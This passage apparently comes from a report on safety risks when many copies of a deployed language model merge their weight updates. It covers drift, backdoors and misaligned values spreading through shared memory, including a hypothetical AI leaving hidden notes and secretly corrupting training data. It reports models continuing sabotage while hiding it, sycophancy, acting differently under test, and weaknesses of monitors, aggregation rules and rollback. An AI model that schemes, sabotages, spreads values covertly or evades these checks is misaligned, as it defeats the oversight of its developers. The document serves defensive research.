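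Merging also removes less of the narrow fault than of the broad one. When the medical update on Qwen was merged with a harmless update that made up 40 per cent of the mix, 37 per cent of the bad medical advice remained, compared with 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. A company that tested the merged model only for broad misconduct could conclude that merging had fixed the problem while the model still gave dangerous medical advice.

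In the main tests, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the harmless update to the same size as the misaligned one. Without rescaling, one strongly aligned partner update removed both faults even at a 10 per cent share of the merge. The experiments covered single merges of two LoRA updates, with deliberately produced misalignment, so the results do not show how drift builds up over many rounds.

Merging might also combine harmless parts into a harmful behaviour that no copy had before. Zhou and Rodolà tested a similar possibility with a harmless skill, extracting a secret word from another model's internal activity. Two models trained on different tasks extracted at most 9.5 per cent of the words, while a model trained on both tasks extracted 23.7 per cent. Merging the first two models gave only 6.2 to 12.6 per cent, so averaging alone did not create the combined skill. However, synchronized copies keep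 training after each merge, and that training could still produce a combined skill.

### Whether agents drift in the same direction

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to a competing one over more than 100,000 tokens. For example, an agent told to maximize profit in a simulated investment fund received messages urging it to care about the environment. All the agents drifted to some degree, seemingly in part because they became more likely to copy patterns in their own earlier text.

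Newer models drift less on this test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment simulation with eight models or variants. Only the oldest, GPT-4o mini, drifted more than slightly over 30 steps of pressure.

But pressure that matches a model's own values can still make it drift from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and an instruction to put one value ahead of another. The code contained comments in support of the other value. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed and the comments supported security checks, it followed the instruction at first but violated it in every run by the ninth task. When it was told to favour security and the comments supported speed, it hardly drifted.

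In terms of the drift model, this looks like a large bias and little noise. The test made that outcome likely because all ten runs faced the same kind of pressure, whereas customers would put different pressures on different copies. But susceptibility also depended on the model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to the instruction in the same test. Since the copies in a fleet all come from one model, they share its weak points, and even varied pressures could push them the same way. Drift in this experiment means departing from instructions, which is not always harmful. GPT-5 mini, for example, drifted toward doing more security checks.

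*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary work, in a simulated household and on websites. The agents stored their experiences in memory and drew on them in later tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. This rate rose sharply at the start for every model and never returned to its original level, although all the stored experiences came from harmless tasks. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. If all the models become less safe through harmless work, copies of one model probably will too, and averaging cannot cancel a loss they share.

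The agents in these tests changed because of text in their context or memory, while their weights stayed fixed. The tests are therefore evidence of which way copies might drift, but not of how large b would be when copies update their weights. Cases like Composer's bad habits are still the best evidence of drift in the weights.

Work can also reward misconduct directly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an experiment that trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding signs that an AI had written it. If a company rewarded a fleet of tutoring copies this way, each copy would learn to hide its involvement, whatever subject it taught. The post also suggests that agents may change their values by reflecting on conflicts between them, such as between being helpful and being honest. Copies that start from the same weights would probably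 resolve many of these conflicts the same way, giving them another shared bias.

### Values that motivate their own spread

So far, drift has spread only because a server averages the copies. Alex Mallen argues that some values would spread because the copies that hold them want them to. He made the argument in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post on the blog of an AI safety organisation. It has four steps:

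1. A model that seems aligned in tests may still adopt a misaligned value in a few unusual situations after release.
2. If the value concerns long-term influence, the copy that holds it has a reason to make future copies share it, because they could then work toward the same end.
3. Long-term memory gives the copy a way to do this. It can write something that other copies will read.
4. Values of this kind therefore tend to become more common during deployment, and many of them are dangerous.

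Mallen imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually acts on this only in trivial ways, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, encouraging later copies to improve AI welfare. The concern could grow strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data of future models.

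The value would start out rare, and its growth would depend on how many copies already held it, so it would be neither noise nor a constant bias. Tests before release may miss it because the developer cannot easily reproduce the long chain of memories that leads to the problem. Mallen called the risk speculative and said nobody had yet seen a clear example.

### Shared memory and shared weights

The argument depends on step 3, in which a copy chooses what to pass on. Shared memory allows this because each copy decides what to write in its notes. Every copy that looks up a note reads the whole text, so having 100 copies doesn't make the note a hundred times weaker. Readers can also write notes of their own. If the number of copies holding a value doubled every round, it would grow from one to more than 100 in seven rounds.

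Weight averaging mostly lacks these features. Training computes each copy's update from that copy's tasks and rewards, and the copy doesn't directly control what the update contains. Wanting to influence other copies doesn't give a copy a larger share of the average. Averaging also keeps the total drift constant, whereas notes can multiply it.

A footnote in Mallen's post makes much the same distinction. If humans rate an AI's behaviour and the company trains it on those ratings, the humans decide what the training reinforces, and the AI has no intended way to pass knowledge to later copies. To use such training as a memory, the AI would already have to be choosing its behaviour to influence its future weights, and it might also have to coordinate with other copies. Even then, Mallen doubts that it could reliably pass on specific conclusions.

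His argument therefore does not carry over to averaging in general, but there are exceptions. The footnote also says that developers might deliberately train models on what earlier copies wrote, so that the models remember it. A copy's notes, code and conversations would then become training data. If only that copy trained on them, averaging would still dilute their effect. But if the developer put them in a shared dataset, every copy could learn the same thing, and the server would receive n similar updates instead of one.

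If the server also weights each copy's update by how much data the copy trained on, a copy could try to gain influence by taking on more work, but it could hardly gain enough to outweigh 99 others.

Averaging is probably more dangerous when the copies also share memory. Suppose one copy of 100 drifts by 0.5 per round. Averaging turns this into a shared drift of 0.005 per round, which would take 400 rounds to reach the threshold of 2. If that copy also writes a note that makes 60 copies in total drift by 0.5 per round, the shared drift is 0.3 per round and crosses the threshold in the seventh round. Averaging builds this drift into the weights of all 100 copies, including the 40 that never acted on the note. Deleting the note afterwards would not undo the change in the weights.

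### Spread during deployment

In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen considered spread during deployment the most plausible way in the near future for an AI to become consistently and deliberately misaligned. In his scenario, the misalignment appears only after release, perhaps when the model first gets an ambitious task with real resources. The model therefore doesn't have to hide it through most of its training and testing, as a model misaligned from the start would. He still thought the outcome quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning.

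Most of the routes Mallen describes go through text or software. Agents could pick up misconduct from a shared codebase or the internet. An agent could also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and use it to alter other copies' instructions, memory files or the servers they run on. He mentions training updates during deployment only as a possible future route.

Mallen's real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. He counts this as a character trait that spread during deployment. It shows that an odd trait can spread quickly across many conversations, but it is weak evidence for his more serious scenario because the trait was conspicuous and there was no sign of a long-term plan.

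Mallen also checked whether companies discuss this kind of spread when they assess the risks of their models. Of the reports he reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos did so explicitly. In it, Anthropic argued that the model was not careful or strategic enough to spread misalignment unnoticed. Mallen largely agreed but expected this to stop being true soon. He also rejected the argument that the next model will be safe because earlier ones did not spread misalignment, since greater ability would make the spread possible.

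### Tests of inherited misconduct

Misconduct spreads through text only if one copy continues what another began. Researchers test whether a model will do this by giving it the record of an unfinished task in which the earlier steps are misaligned. The model may continue the misconduct, correct it or report it.

In Menon and colleagues' investment simulation, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal, and then another model continued from its record for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, although they had resisted the pressure when they started from the beginning. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognised the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Across the investment tests, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

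Part of this may be poor execution rather than a changed goal. In one version of the test, models put new money into the correct shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to rank patients, most models corrected the inherited mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a more serious kind of misconduct, and published its results in April 2026. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. When the record showed that earlier steps had been part of an attempt at sabotage, some of them continued it:

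| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it planned the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its visible output. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 per cent, and UK AISI could not explain the difference. All four models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better in the tests than they would in practice.

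A continuation rate of 7 per cent is too low for sabotage to spread unless each corrupted record reaches many copies. If every copy that continues the sabotage leaves an equally corrupted record, the number of affected copies grows only when more than about 14 copies work from each record. At 3 per cent, the threshold is about 33. An agent that hands its task to a single successor would stay far below these thresholds, but a memory bank or codebase that 100 copies read could exceed them.

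## Checking updates before the merge and undoing a bad one

Clipping, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum use only the updates themselves, and in most tests on language models they stopped little of the harm. A company that runs its own copies can also use other information and tests. It knows which copy sent each update, it may have trusted data and examples of known misconduct, and it can test the merged model before release. If a bad update still gets through, the company can return to a saved version.

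### Comparison with a trusted update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, let the server keep about 100 training examples of its own that it knows to be clean. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the current shared model on the trusted examples, as a copy would, and obtains a reference update g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity cᵢ between each copy's update gᵢ and g₀. The copy's trust score is cᵢ, or 0 if cᵢ is negative.
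3. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates in proportion to their trust scores.

For example, if three updates have similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5, they get 60, 40 and 0 per cent of the weight in the average. Enlarging an update doesn't help an attacker, because step 3 shrinks it again.

The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The attacks included one that they had built specifically to defeat FLTrust:

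| Rule | Error without an attack | Highest error under attack | Success of an enlarged backdoor update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 2% |

The trusted examples are enough to judge updates but not to train a good model. A model trained on them alone misclassified 21 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust. Because the server doesn't rely on a majority, FLTrust still worked on all six datasets tested when 40 per cent of the participants were malicious.

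But the trusted examples have to resemble the copies' work. When Cao and colleagues drew 60 per cent of them from a single class of image, the error on CIFAR-10 rose to 68 per cent under the strongest attack. At 80 per cent, the model did no better than random guessing among the ten classes, even without an attack.

An update can also get a good trust score while most of it goes largely unchecked. If its cosine similarity with the reference is 0.3, the part at right angles to the reference is about 95 per cent as long as the whole update, and a backdoor could lie in that part. Step 3 creates a further risk because it lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones. Cao and colleagues do this because they expect short updates to come mostly from honest participants. But in the tests by Al Mamun and colleagues, the updates that taught a language model to refuse harmless questions were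 smaller than the honest ones.

### A classifier that sets each copy's share

The classifier built by Tao and colleagues, which estimates how likely a LoRA update is to be malicious, needs labelled examples of misconduct instead of trusted examples of the work. To turn it into a defence, they multiplied each copy's share in the average by a factor between 0 and 1. They tried three ways of setting the factor:

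- **Every step:** The classifier checks the update after each of the copy's ten training steps. The factor is the share of steps it has not flagged, with older rounds counting less.
- **Final update:** The server converts the classifier's result for the finished update into a score and averages the scores over the rounds so far.
- **Separate update:** Each copy trains a second LoRA update that serves only for the check. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of its steps, the factor is (1 − ρ)⁷, so one flagged step in ten roughly halves the copy's share and five in ten almost eliminate it.

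The server discards a round if the average factor is below 0.2. Without this rule, a round with only malicious copies would still do full damage, because the shares add up to one no matter how small the factors are.

With three malicious copies out of ten, which trained on harmful answers from BeaverTails, the rule-based safety scores were:

| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
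|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51.7 | 49.4 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Every step | 88.9 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |
| Final update | 84.4 | 82.1 | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| Separate update | 91.9 | 79.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Average without malicious copies | 90.8 | 84.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |

For Llama with LMSYS-Chat, the three versions scored 84 to 92, compared with 52 for plain averaging. But for Qwen with the same data, the first two scored only about 70, slightly below Multi-Krum's 72.9. The separate update came close to full recovery in most settings. It took 3 per cent more training time and twice as much memory.

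False alarms matter more when bad copies are rare. In one Llama test, the version that checks the final update caught every malicious update but also flagged 7.5 per cent of the honest ones. If one copy in 100 were bad, the same rates would produce about seven false alarms for each malicious update caught. Checking the separate update would produce far fewer, because that check rarely flags honest copies.

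Two design choices would weaken the defence against copies that change or cheat. In the first two versions, the server stops revising the factors after round 20 because the classifier becomes less precise as the shared model changes, so a copy that starts to drift in round 21 keeps its good rating. In the third version, each copy trains its own separate update, and an attacker who controls the training could train that update on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. The tests didn't include this attack, since their malicious copies followed the procedure. A company could prevent it by running the separate training itself on each copy's data.

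The classifier also works only for the model it was trained on, and all copies must start their LoRA weights from the same random values that were used when the classifier was trained. A company can meet both conditions for its own copies.

### Testing the merged model

The server can test the merged model's behaviour without identifying the bad copy, but the tests need questions that reveal the fault. Cursor releases a new version of Composer only if its tests find no significant regressions. OpenAI also tested an update to GPT-4o before releasing it on 25 April 2025, but the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about flattery. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April,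 according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update was made centrally rather than by merging copies, but a merged model could pass incomplete tests in the same way.

Random testing can easily miss a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has a 90 per cent chance of not including it.

Slow drift is easier to detect if the company keeps a frozen reference copy from before deployment. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and this rate falls by one percentage point at every merge. With 520 fresh requests per test, chance typically moves the result by about 1.3 points, so a one-point drop from the previous version would not stand out. After five merges, the model's refusal rate is 5 points below the frozen copy's, which is more than twice the uncertainty in the difference.

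The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the usual evaluations lose their validity if a model keeps learning. Evaluators test a fixed model, and the result holds until the next version comes out. If the weights change during use, customers soon have a model that nobody has tested. Repeating the tests helps, but the model could learn from them. It might start to recognise a formal series of probing questions and answer them more cautiously than it answers customers.

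The article suggests several responses: limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state before someone must retest it, detailed logs of what it learned, separation between the parts that hold safety behaviour and the parts that learn, and continuous monitoring by regulators. It describes none of these as fully developed. It also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each batch of updates. Such a check might give a warning before behaviour changes, which would be valuable after a merge because part of a diluted misaligned update can remain in the weights while behaviour stays almost normal. But current methods for examining a model's internals assume that the model stays fixed.

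Synchronization partly solves the problem, because every merge produces a specific version that the company can test. But the copies must not learn while they serve customers, or each would move away from the tested version until the next merge. The company could run two sets of copies, one that serves customers with the last tested weights and another that trains on records of the first set's work.

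### Repairing the merged model

The server can also train the merged model on safe behaviour without identifying the copies that damaged it. Ye and colleagues did this once, after the last of 100 rounds, for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples paired harmful requests with safe answers, and others paired ordinary requests with helpful answers. The examples came from existing datasets, another language model, or the damaged model itself. To get safe answers from the damaged model, they added a reminder that the request was dangerous.

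With three malicious copies out of ten, again trained on BeaverTails, MD-Judge gave these safety scores:

| | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious copies, no repair | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| Malicious copies, no repair | 26.0 | 12.3 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Repair with another model's examples | 84.2 | 82.1 |
| Repair with the damaged model's own examples | 72.9 | 57.7 |

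In the best case, repair raised the score by almost 70 points, to well above the level without an attack. The choice of aggregation rule made little difference after repair, as models merged with seven different rules all scored between 82 and 88. Helpfulness changed little in most cases, although it fell from 4.14 to 3.73 when the damaged LMSYS-Chat model generated its own examples.

This repair addresses a fault the team already knew about. It would probably not help a model that had learned to refuse harmless questions about lawyers, and more examples of refusal might make that fault worse. Good behaviour after the repair also doesn't prove that the harmful change is gone from the weights, since backdoors can survive a lot of clean training. If the malicious copies stay in the fleet, the company also has to repeat the repair. The shared model went through only 1,000 training steps across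 all 100 rounds, so 500 repair steps after every merge would far outweigh what the copies learned.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

FLTrust and the classifier both require the server to inspect each copy's update. Some federated systems prevent this because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) cites experiments that reconstructed training examples from gradients alone.

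Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else. Each pair of copies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose copies A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and −2 for a certain weight. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 25:

- A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10.
- C sends −2 − 17 − 25 = −44.

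The sum is 6, the same as for the original updates, but none of the three messages reveals a copy's own number. The server also can't tell whether one of the hidden updates is enormous, because it has only the sum, which a single bad copy can set to any value.

The protection depends on an honest server. Gilbert points out that a malicious server could invent fake participants. If all of a phone's partners are fake, the server knows every random number and can subtract them to recover the phone's update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) deals with servers that may be Byzantine. Even a correctly computed sum can include a harmful update.

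*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) combines privacy with the median by replacing sorting with counting. For each weight, the participants jointly compute how many of their values are at or below a proposed number. If more than half are, the median is also at or below that number. Otherwise, it is higher. Each count halves the remaining range, so finding a median between −2 and 2 to within 0.01 takes nine counts. A bad participant can change each count by at most one, however extreme its value.

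Small committees count under encryption and add noise to each count so that the result reveals little about any one participant. In experiments with up to a million participants, this method needed almost a thousand times less communication per participant than the closest alternative. It still works when up to a quarter of the participants are bad. At a moderate privacy setting (ρ = 1 for this one weight), asking nine questions requires noise of about two participants in each count. That much noise is negligible among a million participants but could easily change the result in a fleet of seven.

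The method also has the median's weaknesses, such as ignoring a skill that only one copy has learned. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which helps when honest copies differ, is harder to make private. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) explains that even which updates are neighbours must be kept secret from everyone.

A company that owns every copy of its model can avoid the conflict by inspecting the updates, unless it has promised its customers not to. If it hid the updates from itself, it would lose the best evidence of where a fault came from.

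### Separate groups and staged release

Another way to limit the damage is to send each merge to fewer copies. In *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), the server divides the participants into groups, trains one model per group and chooses each answer by a vote among the models. A bad participant can corrupt only its own group's model. Suppose seven of nine groups would give the right answer and two would give the same wrong one. Each bad participant can switch one vote from right to wrong, which cuts the lead of five votes by two, so it takes at least three bad participants to make the wrong answer win.

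Nakada and colleagues put participants with different kinds of data in each group, so that each group's model learns the whole task. On image classification, this grouping tolerated nearly twice as many malicious participants as random grouping did. Voting suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, because free-form replies such as a chatbot's would rarely match. A company could still use a vote for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an agent may delete a file.

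Even without a vote, splitting the copies into groups makes it less likely that all of them become harmful. In the earlier drift model with a shared bias of 0.06 per round, merging all 100 copies gave a 16 per cent chance that all of them were harmful after 25 rounds. With five separate groups of 20, that chance is 0.4 per cent. But the expected number of harmful copies rises from 16 to 33, because smaller groups cancel less of the individual noise. One corrupted update also has five times as much influence within its group as it would in a merge of all 100 copies. However, a group that behaves differently from the other four is a warning sign. If all five drift the same way, only a comparison with a frozen copy will show it.

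Alex Mallen's post for Redwood Research proposes similar limits on the spread of values through memory. Developers could keep several independent memory banks, run some copies without memory, delete memories periodically, or reset the model to an earlier training checkpoint. They could also use a copy without the shared memories to monitor the others. This monitor might miss misconduct because it lacks context, and it would cost more to run because it couldn't reuse the working copy's computation. If the copies also merge their weights, the monitor needs old weights as well as an empty memory, or it will drift with the others.

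Mallen adds that a model that was not seriously misaligned at the start can help look for the problem, for instance by reading the memory bank for signs of spreading values. Its help becomes unreliable once it has come to endorse those values. He expects that using the model this way, repeating the safety audits and adding a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. But repeated audits take staff time, and the auditors may already be busy with the next model.

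A staged release limits how many copies a bad merge reaches at first. The company gives a new merge to five of its 100 copies, watches them for a day or two, and then updates the rest. This catches frequent, obvious faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000 and the five copies handle 20,000 conversations during the trial, the chance of seeing it even once is about 18 per cent. The company should also keep updates from those five copies out of the shared model until the trial ends, because they build on weights it hasn't yet approved.

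### How many rounds to undo

The simplest way to undo a bad merge is to restore a checkpoint from before it. Suppose the company merges every h hours and notices the fault D hours after the bad merge. It then has to undo

⌊D/h⌋ + 1

merges, where the brackets mean rounding down. The count includes the bad merge and every later one:

| Delay before detection | Merging every 5 hours | Every day | Every week |
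|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 days | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 days | 145 | 31 | 5 |

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, while OpenAI took about three days to start withdrawing its GPT-4o update.

Merging less often means fewer merges to undo, but the company loses more of what the copies learned. The last good checkpoint contains nothing from the h hours before the bad merge, so the company loses D + h hours of learning. With a delay of three days, that is 77 hours if it merges every five hours and ten days if it merges every week. However, a longer interval leaves more time for tests, which may catch the fault before release.

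Some faults don't show at first. In the test by Biswas and colleagues, the shared behaviour looked normal for about ten rounds while the backdoor built up. If the same happened with merges every five hours, and nobody noticed the fault for another three days, the company would have to undo 25 merges instead of 15. Restoring the last version that passed its tests would leave most of the hidden change in place, and the fault could soon return.

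Storage should rarely be an obstacle for LoRA updates. Each update in Tao and colleagues' Llama tests had 3.4 million weights, so 145 checkpoints at two bytes per weight would take about one gigabyte. Keeping every update from 100 copies over the same period would take about 100 gigabytes and let the company see when a particular copy began to change.

### Removing one copy's contribution

Rollback also discards what the honest copies learned. Removing only the bad contribution would be better, but subtracting the old update isn't enough. *FedTrident* (2026) explains that each shared model affects all later training, so excluding a malicious participant doesn't remove its past influence. In the earlier rough model of a fading backdoor, about half of a shift is left after 14 rounds, so subtracting the whole original shift at that point would leave the weights shifted about half as far in the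 opposite direction.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful subtraction. The server averages each malicious participant's last ten updates, then adjusts the result to harm the model's performance on a small clean dataset as much as possible. It moves the shared model in the opposite direction for ten rounds while the honest participants keep training. After that, only the honest training continues.

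On CIFAR-10, the new method reduced a backdoor's success rate from 88.2 to 1.3 per cent and left ordinary accuracy at 84.4 per cent. Retraining from scratch without the malicious participants reduced the success rate to 0.2 per cent, with 84.5 per cent accuracy, but took 200 rounds instead of 50. An older method, FedRecover, reconstructs the training history from stored updates, and it took longer than retraining in a test on handwritten digits. Some of the new method's recovery probably comes from training by honest participants, which weakens many backdoors by itself.

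In these experiments, the server already knew which participants were malicious. A company that can't identify the bad copy doesn't know which updates to subtract, and under ordinary secure aggregation it would not have the individual updates. *PDLRecover* (2025) tries to reconstruct a clean model from stored history while keeping the participants' models private, but it also begins by removing the malicious participants.

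Rollback and subtraction change only the weights. Notes in a shared memory bank, code that the copies wrote and records kept for later training would remain. Copies restored from a clean checkpoint could read the same notes or train on the same records and drift again, so the company has to search or delete that material from the period it is undoing.
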